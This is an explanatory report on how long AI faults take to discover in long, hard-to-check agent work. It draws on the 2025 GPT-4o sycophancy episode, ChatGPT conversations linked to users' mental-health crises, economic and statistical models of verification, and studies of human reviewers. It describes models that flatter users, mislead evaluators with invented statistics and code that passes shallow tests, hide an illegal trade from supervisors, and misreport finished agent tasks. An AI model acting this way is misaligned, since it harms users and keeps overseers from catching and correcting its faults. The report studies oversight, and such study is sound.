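# Whether AI misbehavior takes longer to discover as tasks grow longer and harder to check

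## What discovery delay is, and how short it is for chat

Discovery delay is the time between an AI system doing something wrong and a person recognizing it as wrong. When a chatbot answers a simple question wrongly, the delay may be a few seconds, because the person who asked is already reading the reply. But companies now also give work to agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or a code repository. Some of those tasks would take a skilled person hours or days, and often nobody follows the agent's work as it happens. The agent returns a body of code or a finished analysis, and checking it can take almost as much effort as redoing the work.

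This report uses "fault" for both errors and misbehavior, because an outsider often can't tell them apart and the difference often doesn't matter for the timing of discovery. An error is an honest mistake. Misbehavior is conduct that the developer or user did not want and would object to if they saw it, such as hiding an unfinished task, inventing data or exceeding permission.

Two questions are easy to confuse: whether people now find faults later in hard-to-check work than in chat answers, and whether the delay will grow as models improve. Delays in agent work could be long now and shrink later, if checking tools improve faster than the work gets harder. They could also be short now, while models still make clumsy mistakes, and lengthen as those mistakes become subtler. Logs and dated incidents help answer the first question, but answering the second requires a trend or a theory.

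Discovery delay comes up in a dispute over whether developers can make AI safe by trial and repair. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI training to evolution, which produced creatures whose wants nobody could have predicted. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that training controls a network much more precisely than natural selection controls a brain, and that chatbots became more controllable because developers "deployed LLMs, observed problems, and patched those problems over successive versions." Developers can't patch a problem until they observe it, and the essay doesn't estimate how long that takes.

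### From fault to repair

Suppose a company tells an agent to move its billing records to a new system. The misbehavior occurs on a Monday, when the agent skips a batch it cannot convert and reports that it moved every record. On Wednesday an engineer sees that the record count is four hundred short but attributes the gap to duplicates, so she has seen the evidence without recognizing it. Three weeks later a customer asks about a missing invoice, and she realizes what the low count meant. She still has to trace the loss to the agent, since a colleague's script or the old database could also have caused it. Then the company tells the affected customers, and somebody restores the records and changes how the agent works.

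There are six stages, which don't always come in this order: occurrence, someone seeing the evidence, recognition, tracing, disclosure and correction. A company can switch off a faulty model long before anyone understands the cause, and affected people sometimes know about the problem before the company does.

In this example, the discovery delay runs from the Monday to the customer's question, a little over three weeks. It was that long because the fault was silent, meaning it caused no visible failure when it occurred. If the agent had wiped the live database, someone would have called within minutes.

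Disclosure delay is a separate quantity, the time from discovery until affected parties or the public hear of the fault. Discovery delay depends on how hard the fault is to see, while disclosure delay depends on lawyers, contracts, unfinished security fixes and embarrassment. If a company finds a fault within the hour and publishes four months later, nearly all of that time is disclosure delay, but an outsider who counts from the event to the newspaper story would mistake it for discovery delay. This mistake is easy to make because the publication date is often the only firm date on the public record, and anyone dating the agent incidents of 2026 has to guard against it.

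The engineer in the example found one skipped batch, which is single-case discovery. Pattern discovery means establishing whether the model tends to skip batches and report success. She can't do that from one invoice, because it takes someone with access to many cases to compare them. Either kind of discovery can happen without the other. A thousand users can each notice an oddity and dismiss it, so nobody recognizes the pattern for months. A laboratory can also establish in tests that its model cheats on one task in fifty and still not know which of last week's customer jobs it cheated on.

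### Length and checking cost

A long task here is one that would take a skilled person hours or more. A task is harder to check when it takes more time, skill or money to tell whether the work is sound. Length and difficulty of checking are different properties, though people are tempted to treat them as one because longer work tends to be harder to check.

Finding the prime factors of a very large number may take an agent days and a lot of computing power, but anyone can check the answer in under a second by multiplying the factors together. By contrast, a chatbot takes two seconds to tell a chemist that nobody has ever tried a certain compound against a certain disease. A specialist may then need a week to check that claim in the literature, some of it in languages she doesn't read.

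This affects how to read almost any comparison. If faults in eight-hour tasks are discovered later than faults in eight-minute tasks, the reason may be length, or the eight-hour tasks may have been harder to check. In the second case, faults in longer tasks that come with a quick and reliable test should not take longer to discover, and some short answers that are hard to check deserve more suspicion than they get.

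### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Both quantities are low for an ordinary chat answer. The best-documented example of how quickly people can then discover misbehavior is GPT-4o, the default model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. An update that April made the model sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as single-mindedly pursuing human approval, typically with flattering or overly agreeable replies.

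OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April, completed it on Friday, and spent the next two days monitoring early usage and user feedback. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April, they began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

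OpenAI does not give the hour of the first complaint. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the most vocal users objected "right away". One of them had jokingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it answered that the idea had potential.

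That makes about three days from the first exposure to the company's recognition, and about five to the end of the rollback. Disclosure hardly arises as a separate stage, since the people affected were telling the company. OpenAI published a first explanation within the week and the longer one on Friday 2 May. (Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, supplied other fast cases the same year.)

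Discovery was fast because the fault was visible in single replies and users could compare the new version with the one they had used the day before. The number of users must have helped too. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If only one in a million of them had complained, that would still have made 500 complaints about the same model within a few days. Patterns are easy to find with that many reports. A firm that runs an agent forty times a month on its own confidential files has far less evidence to work with.

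The three days count from release, but OpenAI had been testing the model before then. Staff ran offline evaluations, which were fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. In-house experts also did what the company calls vibe checks, talking with each candidate model and judging how it felt. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured deception and hallucination, but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. Finally, it ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and recording their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage.

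The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B testers liked the model. None of the deployment tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and the company was researching emotional reliance. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

User approval was also part of the cause. OpenAI explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes together seem to have weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company therefore relied partly on user approval in both training and testing the model. Sycophancy will pass a test of whether users like the model, and may even raise the score.

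The accounts differ on how clearly the experts recognized the problem before launch. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some worried more about tone and style and some felt the model's behavior was slightly off. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone found the candidate too eager to validate the user with over-the-top language and created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. If the employees are right, people inside the company recognized the fault before the full public release, and the delay that followed was in acting on it. OpenAI concedes that it weighed the experts' unease against the good numbers and chose to follow the numbers. In both accounts, a few experienced people who talked with the model before launch were the first to detect something wrong.

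### The slow case from the same spring

The version OpenAI rolled back to was itself sycophantic. It dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote after the April episode that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. By then the March version had been out for about a month without a rollback, and people looked back at its milder sycophancy only after the April version made the problem worse.

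For some users the consequences were serious. In March, Altman and other executives began to receive puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the messages and asked colleagues to look into them. In terms of the stages above, people at OpenAI had now seen the evidence, but it came as praise, and the company had no way to tell how common such conversations were. Its investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but nobody was yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

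The conversations went on through the spring and summer, some for many hours a day. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality, and a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Some people recovered within hours, while for others the effects lasted weeks or months. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to the chatbot about suicide in March and took his life in April. Its last messages to him included instructions for a noose. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died.

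Hill and Valentino-DeVries give no single date for when OpenAI recognized the pattern, but it came somewhere between one and three months after the emails, depending on how much one thinks the company understood by the end of April. By their account, OpenAI pieced it together from the April episode, the users' reports and a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study, from the previous autumn, combined a survey of more than 4,000 users with a month-long trial of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this is a correlation, and unhappy people may simply use it more. By June the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was presenting his team's work for vulnerable users to the rest of the company. Correction took longer. A new default model, GPT-5, arrived in August and pushed back more against delusional thinking,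 and a further update followed in October.

Heidecke's team measured the scale only after August. In a statistical sample of conversations, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to 560,000 people, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Neither figure measures how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many of its 800 million weekly users would be in crisis whatever it wrote to them. The Times's cases, by contrast, are only the ones reporters found, and nobody knows how many others there were. Any collection of known delays has this gap, which statisticians call censoring.

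Still, the contrast with the April update is hard to dismiss. Both faults appeared in the same company's product within a few months, but the April one was discovered in days and this one took months. Having many users did not help this time, because those best placed to notice the fault welcomed the replies and did not see anything wrong with them. When GPT-5 replaced the older model, some users complained that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend.

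The fault was also hard to see in any one message. A reply that calls somebody's idea brilliant is quick to read and seems polite. The four-hundredth such reply to a man who has stopped sleeping is a problem, but a reader would need to know the whole history, and something about the man, to see that. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory that helped to compare GPT-5 with its predecessor, found the new model much better at responding to specific symptoms but still unable to pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges.

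The three-day figure therefore holds for chat faults that users can see and that bother them. People in the long conversations could see the text, but it did not bother them. With an agent, the problem is usually that the fault is hard to see. The customer whose billing records went missing would have minded a great deal, but anyone checking had only a report that the job was done.

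## What theory predicts about checking cost and delay

The argument that discovery delays will grow has four premises:

1. Work costs more to check as it gets longer and calls for more expertise.
2. People check less when checking costs more.
3. Faults in unchecked work come to light only when somebody uses the work and something goes wrong.
4. As models improve, people give them longer and more expert work.

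If all four premises are true, more and more AI output goes out unchecked, and any faults in it stay hidden until use exposes them. This can happen even if the models don't become worse or more deceptive. All four premises are plausible, but none holds for every kind of work.

Some support for premise 1 comes from *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, an essay that draws on its author's experience at METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. A one-minute programming task might be a ten-line function, which is easy to define and score. A fifteen-minute task might be a small data-processing script, which is still fairly easy to score. An eight-hour task involves design taste. A month-long task may involve talking to a client or writing code that other people can maintain, which no program can readily test. Longer tasks also tend to need specialized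 knowledge. The essay is about why models fail on such tasks, but the same features also make the work harder to review, because a reviewer can't quickly tell whether it succeeded if nobody has defined success precisely.

There are exceptions even at METR, which scores its longer tasks by algorithm. A task ten times as long may also contain fewer than ten times as many faults, according to the essay, because the failure rate that researchers fit to AI agents falls as a task goes on.

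Premise 2 needs a qualification. Long tasks are often worth more than short ones, so people may still pay for expensive checks on them, as they do for bridges and new drugs. Checking should decline only where its cost rises faster than the loss it could prevent. Premise 3 is also a simplification, because auditors, rivals and whistleblowers find faults too, and agents sometimes report their own mistakes.

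### The economic version

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn much of this argument into equations. They give every task two costs, which in words are:

- cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)
- cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback latency ÷ expert's experience

Complexity here means the number of things someone would have to measure to get the task right. Feedback latency is the time before the true outcome becomes known, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment.

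Catalini and colleagues calculate the cost of verification by multiplying an expert's wage by the latency, the time she must wait to see how things turn out, and dividing by her experience. They count the whole wait, even when she isn't working, because she is answerable for the outcome throughout. If she earns $100 an hour and has one unit of experience, verification costs $100 when the latency is one hour and $200,000 when it is a year, or about 2,000 working hours, even if she needs only an afternoon to read the work. Experience lowers the cost because it helps her foresee the outcome, but it also raises her wage, and if both double, the cost stays the same.

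In Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm automates a task when the machine costs less than a person's wage, and it can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than a set budget. The dangerous tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. The paper expects competing firms to automate them anyway, because each firm saves money by skipping the check, while much of the damage from a rare disaster falls on other people. It defines the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that agents can do affordably minus the share that people can verify affordably.

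This gap can differ from the share of tasks that firms automate without being able to verify them. If agents can affordably do 60% of tasks and people can affordably verify 60%, the gap is zero. But the two groups may overlap by as little as 20% of all tasks, which would leave 40% automatable but unverifiable. Catalini and colleagues define the overlap separately as the "verifiable share", which is more useful than the gap for studying discovery delay.

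They expect the gap to widen because more computing power lowers the cost of automating work but not the cost of having a human check it. They also expect expertise to decline, because people become experts partly by doing routine work. If agents take over that work, fewer juniors will learn enough to check it later. Meanwhile, the experts who correct an agent's output produce the data that trains its successor.

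Given the two cost formulas, more computing power must expand what firms automate without expanding what people can verify. But the formulas are assumptions, and the crucial one is that computing power doesn't help with checking. Catalini and colleagues relax this assumption by letting firms use AI to check AI, at a cost that falls toward zero as computing power grows. In the model, this closes the gap between what firms automate and what can be verified. They then add a penalty for errors that the agent and its checker share, reasoning that two systems with the same architecture have the same blind spots. The penalty multiplies the rate at which agents drift away from what people want, and they assume it is much greater than one. A small penalty could reverse the pessimistic conclusion, so that conclusion depends heavily on how well automated checkers perform in tests.

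Catalini and colleagues also assume the drift, making alignment (how far the agents do what people intend) decline in proportion to the gap. As evidence that agents misbehave where nobody can verify them, they cite laboratory experiments, including one in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader in a simulation, made an illegal trade and hid its reason from its supervisors. This shows that a model can conceal misconduct, but not how long a real firm would take to notice.

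The theory predicts which tasks firms will hand over to agents. It doesn't predict the discovery delay for any given task, because feedback latency, which is very close to that delay, is a fixed input for each task. If the theory is right, average delay rises because firms give agents more of the work in which faults have always taken a long time to appear.

### A simple model of one fault

Reviewing and use both expose faults, and a small model shows how they combine. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Let *h* be the chance that somebody discovers a particular fault on a given day:

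*h* = *r* × *d* + *u*

*r* is the number of reviews per day, *d* is the chance that a review catches the fault, and *u* is the chance that ordinary use exposes it on a given day. If *h* is constant, discovery takes 1/*h* days on average.

Suppose somebody reads a chat answer once a day, with a 60% chance of spotting the fault each time, and there is a 10% chance per day that acting on the answer exposes it. Then *h* is 1 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and the mean delay is 1.4 days. For a long code change, suppose someone reviews the code every twenty days on average, with a 20% chance of catching the fault each time, and has a 0.5% chance per day of encountering it in use. Then *h* is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.005 = 0.015, and the mean delay is 67 days.

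Discovery times would vary widely around the mean. Half of such faults would be found within about 46 days, but one in twenty would still be undiscovered after 200 days.

If the fault in the code makes the program crash on half of all days, the mean delay drops to about two days, however rarely anyone reviews the code. For silent faults, reviewing matters much more. If the team stops reviewing altogether, the mean goes from 67 days to 200. If the reviews continue but the reviewer catches only one fault in ten, it is 100 days. (Experiments on human checkers give some idea of realistic catch rates.)

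The weakest assumption is that the daily chance stays constant. Many teams review a code change only once, before they adopt it. With the same catch rate, a single review on the first day finds 20% of the faults. The other 80% go undiscovered for an average of 200 days, so the overall mean is 160 days.

### Rarity, volume and trust

Pattern discovery is a different problem because many people can run into the same fault. Suppose users give a model *N* tasks a day, a share *f* of the results contain the fault, and somebody notices and reports each faulty result with probability *q*. The mean wait for a first report is then 1/(*N* × *f* × *q*) days.

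| Situation | Tasks per day (*N*) | Share faulty (*f*) | Chance of a report (*q*) | Mean wait for first report | Faulty results by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 20 days | 1,000 |
| The fault becomes ten times rarer | 5,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 200 days | 1,000 |
| Use also grows a hundredfold | 500,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2 days | 1,000 |
| Users also become a tenth as likely to report | 500,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 20 days | 10,000 |

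A more capable model commits a given fault less often, so the fault takes longer to discover. But it also attracts more users, which shortens the delay. Theory alone does not determine which effect is larger.

The last column doesn't rely on such a guess. The average number of faulty results before the first report is 1/*q*, which doesn't depend on how common the fault is or how many people use the model. More users find the pattern sooner in calendar time, but they also produce faulty work faster, and the two effects cancel out. Only a better chance of noticing and reporting a faulty result lowers the average.

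That chance may well be low. Dan Luu writes in *Bug blindness* that he sees hundreds to thousands of software bugs a week, while most people he talks to don't. He concluded that they run into the same bugs without noticing. When he pointed bugs out to friends, the interested ones began to see them too after a few weeks. This is one man's experience, but it suggests that attention and training can raise *q* even if the software stays the same.

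Trust is likely to make users check less often. A user who has had fifty good reports in a row from an agent has less reason to read the fifty-first closely. In the single-fault model, if trust makes users review the long code change one-fifth as often, the mean delay rises from 67 days to 143. Reviewing less can be sensible if faults have become rare enough, but the remaining faults will stay hidden longer.

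Recognizing a pattern also takes more than one report, because a single complaint looks like a fluke. If a developer acts only after ten reports, the mean wait is ten times as long as for the first, or 200 days at the starting point in the table.

Improvement can also raise the average delay for a reason unrelated to trust. Suppose a model commits ten faults in every thousand tasks. Nine are obvious and people find them within a day, but the tenth takes 200 days to find, so the average delay is about 21 days. If the developer then fixes the nine obvious faults, the average rises to 200 days, even though the model commits a tenth as many faults and the remaining one is no harder to find than before. Anyone who sees the average delay rise therefore needs to know how the number of faults has changed before treating the rise as bad news.

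### How censoring distorts the averages

Real records contain only the faults that somebody has found. Suppose an agent commits ten faults, and people find six of them after an average of five days. If a later review finds the other four, each after 200 days, the recorded average delay rises from five days to (6 × 5 + 4 × 200) ÷ 10, or 83 days, even though the agent has committed no new faults.

The median is more robust in this example because more than half of the faults were found early. It would also fail if most were still hidden.

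Medical researchers face a milder form of the problem. When a trial ends, they don't know how long the surviving patients will live, but they know how many there are and can allow for them. Nobody knows how many faults remain undiscovered. Estimating the number requires planting known faults and seeing how many are found, or checking a random sample of finished work far more thoroughly than usual.

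Censoring also makes recent models' faults seem quicker to discover. A fault from a month ago can't yet have a recorded delay of more than a month, while one from two years ago can. A chart of recorded delays by date of occurrence will therefore tend to slope downward at its right-hand end, even if nothing has changed. To look for a trend, researchers have to compare old and new faults over the same length of time after each occurred, for example by measuring the share found within thirty days. Calculating that share requires an estimate of the total number of faults.

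### Whether checking is easier than doing

Premise 1 is that the effort of checking rises, but it doesn't specify how that effort compares with the effort of doing the work. If checking always takes a small fraction of the effort of doing the work, people can keep up with agents for a long time. Many AI researchers think something like this is true.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on how people might oversee advanced AI, Jan Leike argues that evaluating is easier than doing in many areas of life, though he allows that there are exceptions. Spectators can tell who is winning a match even if they couldn't play at that level, and people who could never build a smartphone can still work out which one they prefer.

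The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, sorts tasks by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do, such as writing an essay full of factual claims, or proposing a new diet, which takes one sentence to describe but would take years to test.

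People can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. An answer key makes a competition mathematics problem trivial to check, and a thorough set of tests does the same for a good deal of code. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The tasks best suited to training have answers that everyone agrees on and checks that are quick, accurate, and easy to run on many solutions at once. Ideally, the checks also rank solutions by quality instead of only passing or failing them.

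If Wei is right, models will improve fastest at the work that is easiest to check, where misbehavior should be discovered sooner. But people also use models for tasks that developers couldn't score in training. For example, a company that likes how an agent fixes bugs may soon ask it for a market analysis.

Wei writes that it takes a team of engineers years to build a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can see whether photographs load, but not whether the site leaks passwords or will collapse when its traffic triples. Alperen Keles, whose essay on the subject Wei recommends, argues that checking involves more than running tests, because somebody first has to decide what to test for, and two people would not write exactly the same tests for the same system.

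There is also a counterexample from mathematics. It is easy to write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. The usual reply is that an employer doesn't need such a method, because she can send back any program she can't follow and ask for a simpler one. This works as long as she can tell which programs she doesn't understand, so it fails if a program looks simple but contains a trick.

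Finding a fault can take much longer than confirming it. A security specialist may need weeks to find a hole in a large program, but once she points to the line, a colleague may be able to confirm it in minutes. Showing that the program has no holes is much harder than either. People who are optimistic about checking tend to be thinking of confirmation, while pessimists tend to be thinking of showing that there are no faults. Discovery is between the two in difficulty, since it only requires one person to find and recognize one fault. Most of the delay is probably search time, so more searchers, human or automated, could shorten it.

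John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, doubts that even confirming an answer is always easy. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* he imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. One AI adviser tells the lord the powder will explode, and another tells him it lets people see distant places. The lord can't tell which is right without a lot of chemistry, and letting them debate won't help. His only other option is to mix the powder himself, following instructions he has no reason to trust.

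In Wentworth's other cases, people never check for the right problem. A user asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works as promised, but she doesn't think to ask whether someone could turn the design into a bomb. His historical example is leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly. No short laboratory test would have shown what it did to people. A test would have had to run for decades on a large population, and the public's use of leaded gasoline was in effect that test.

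Wentworth extends the point to delegation in general in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He thinks most of the goods in his house are bad in ways that buyers don't notice, and he expects the same of AI safety research that people delegate to AI. An unnoticed flaw may not matter much in a refrigerator, but it matters more in research that other people will build on.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth's argument most relevant to trends is that training on human approval fixes some problems but also favors faults that people systematically overlook. This can happen even if the model isn't clever and doesn't intend to deceive anyone. He compares it to a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. They stop the program from reporting errors, so it fails silently, and the dashboard looks better while customers are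 no better off. In the single-fault model, this means that training itself lowers *d*, the chance that a review catches the fault. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update is a partial example, since approval helped to cause a fault that many users enjoyed. But other users complained within days, which is evidence against the strongest version of Wentworth's claim.

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes a world in which the delay might never end. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but badly for helping Bob decide whether he should. Reducing reported crime is likewise easier to measure than preventing crime. As optimization gets more powerful, Christiano expects the measurable substitute to drift away from the real goal. Police forces might suppress complaints, and investors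 might be surrounded by advisers who make them feel influential. People would notice and correct such problems until the system became too complicated to follow. There might never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, in which case an average of known delays would leave out the most important fault.

### Why delays might stay short

Much work fails visibly when people use it. If payroll software miscalculates wages, employees will notice by the end of the month, whether or not anyone read the code. In the model, this is a large *u*, which can make up for having no review at all. Writing payroll software is also long, expert work, so neither length nor difficulty guarantees a long delay. But use does little to shorten the delay when the harm is rare or slow, or falls on someone who can't trace it back. Catalini and colleagues give the example of an automated hedge fund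 that earns steady returns by taking on hidden risk and looks excellent by every measure until it collapses.

Optimists also point out that a large *N* means many users search for faults in parallel. This may help more with AI models than with human workers. Copies of one model share the same bad habits, so a fault that one customer finds affects the others too, whereas one contractor's bad habits reveal little about another's. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) treats this similarity as a danger, because shared weights and training may make errors in AI research more correlated than those of human researchers. Correlated errors are harder to catch by comparing answers, but once someone catches one, people know what to look for elsewhere. That only helps if customers tell the developer or each other, which firms with confidential projects may be slow to do.

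Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu argue that developers also learn from repeated failures. Wentworth agrees that this kind of learning works in most technical fields, but he worries about developers who stop once they see no more problems, without asking whether the problems are gone or only harder to see. An independent search for faults after the repair could help to determine which has happened.

### Hubinger's view that people can still review the work

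In late 2025, Evan Hubinger discussed how close models were to the point where checking becomes impossible, and how fast they were approaching it, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He adapted the piece from a document for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that developers really hadn't yet run into the problem of overseeing systems smarter than themselves, and that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly. Some transcripts were so long that help from another model was very useful, but only because the model under review was "doing a lot of stuff", not because any of it was beyond human understanding.

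Hubinger expected this to change, because he thought overseeing models by their behavior was very likely to become harder as they grew more capable. He had more hope for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, because he saw no fundamental reason why it should get harder with scale. A more capable model may be better at pretending to behave well during a test, but it isn't clearly better at not thinking about the pretense.

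Part of his evidence was that the misaligned behavior developers had accidentally produced so far was easy to detect. The models wrote their bad intentions into their visible reasoning, or misbehaved openly in made-up scenarios. Censoring weakens this evidence, because any models that hid their misbehavior well wouldn't have been on his list. Developers do search for such behavior on purpose, so the list has some value, but it can't rule out misbehavior that nobody detected.

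It is hard to say whether his view has held since then. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, from May 2026, warns that AI research agents may produce arguments that humans cannot evaluate, but that possibility alone doesn't refute him. Refuting him would require an actual case in which a competent reviewer had the full record and plenty of time but still failed to recognize a fault. A fault that stayed hidden for months because nobody opened the log wouldn't count.

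Unread logs matter just as much for discovery delay as logs that people can't understand. Catalini and colleagues note that a manager who can judge one agent's output may not have enough hours to check a hundred agents working at once. Even if Hubinger is right that people can understand everything the agents do, delays could grow because nobody has time to read it.

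## Experiments on people who check AI work

Even a reviewer with time to read everything may approve faulty work. In the single-fault model, *d* is the chance that a review catches the fault. Experimenters can estimate *d* by asking people to review AI outputs that the experimenters already know are right or wrong. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and *d* is roughly one minus this rate.

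### Short answers under a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested something close to Wentworth's prediction that training on human approval favors the faults people overlook. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers collect people's ratings of outputs, train a reward model to predict those ratings, then train the language model to score well with the reward model.

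In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. They earned more money for correct verdicts. They judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

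The reading task had two versions. One used a reward model that imitated human judgments of such answers, and the other used a reward model built from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies.

| Task | False acceptances, before → after | All wrong verdicts, before → after | p-value for the rise in wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 0.003 |
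| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 0.003 |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 0.049 |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more correct, but people approved them more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points. On the reading task, the evaluators ended up accepting more than half of the wrong answers, which is worse than they would have done by flipping a coin.

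The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But three minutes was too short to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) and would take most people about a quarter of an hour. The readers must have been searching for the relevant part instead, and the trained model's arguments, some with invented statistics or quotations picked to fit, gave them a reason to stop searching.

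The programming result shows more directly how a model can learn to pass a check. Because Wen and colleagues had no large set of human ratings for programs, they first watched their evaluators work. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. After training, the model produced incorrect programs that passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, whereas the original model's incorrect programs typically failed the first one. The new programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests.

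### The dispute over the cause

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that errors in the setup produced much of this effect. They inspected the code and found that it cut each story to 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of the average length. Using GPT-4o as a judge, they estimate that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given any of the story, so it had no way to learn which answers were right, though it could still learn which arguments sounded convincing.

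Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the reading task with the general reward, using a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information in the original study was deliberate, because real evaluators also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper doesn't mention this.

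The critique's experiments covered only one of the three settings and used no human evaluators. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy fell to little better than chance, but the original pattern didn't return, so something other than the missing text must have contributed to that pattern. In the programming task, they found that training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they didn't retrain that model.

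They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and don't dispute that the evaluators accepted more wrong outputs after the training. So the experiment still shows that catch rates can drop sharply while people put in the same effort. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary training causes such a drop, and the models were small even for 2024. A better experiment is needed to support the prediction that discovery delays will grow because developers train on approval.

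### Checking a finished agent run

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, used tasks closer to the work that people now delegate to AI. They ran three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and keeps a record of its steps, with screenshots. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm who already knew something about agents.

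In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. The person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to compare ticket prices at an aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which showed three items in the cart when there were only two. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

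In the second study, participants judged finished runs using three kinds of summary. They recognized 39% of the wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited explanation, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart makes it easy to recognize a sensible plan, but the faults were mostly in how the agent carried out a single step.

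The third study comes closer than the other experiments to measuring time to detection. Twelve new people judged runs by a GPT-5 agent, half of them in the ordinary interface and half in a new one that linked the checklist to the record. Half the results were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per run and could use the web freely.

Participants took an average of 271 seconds to correctly reject a result with the ordinary interface and 230 seconds with the new one, a difference of 0.65 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from 1.54 faster to 0.12 slower). Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary interface and 77% with the new one. This difference of 0.18 standard deviations (interval −0.52 to 0.94) is too small and uncertain to count as an improvement.

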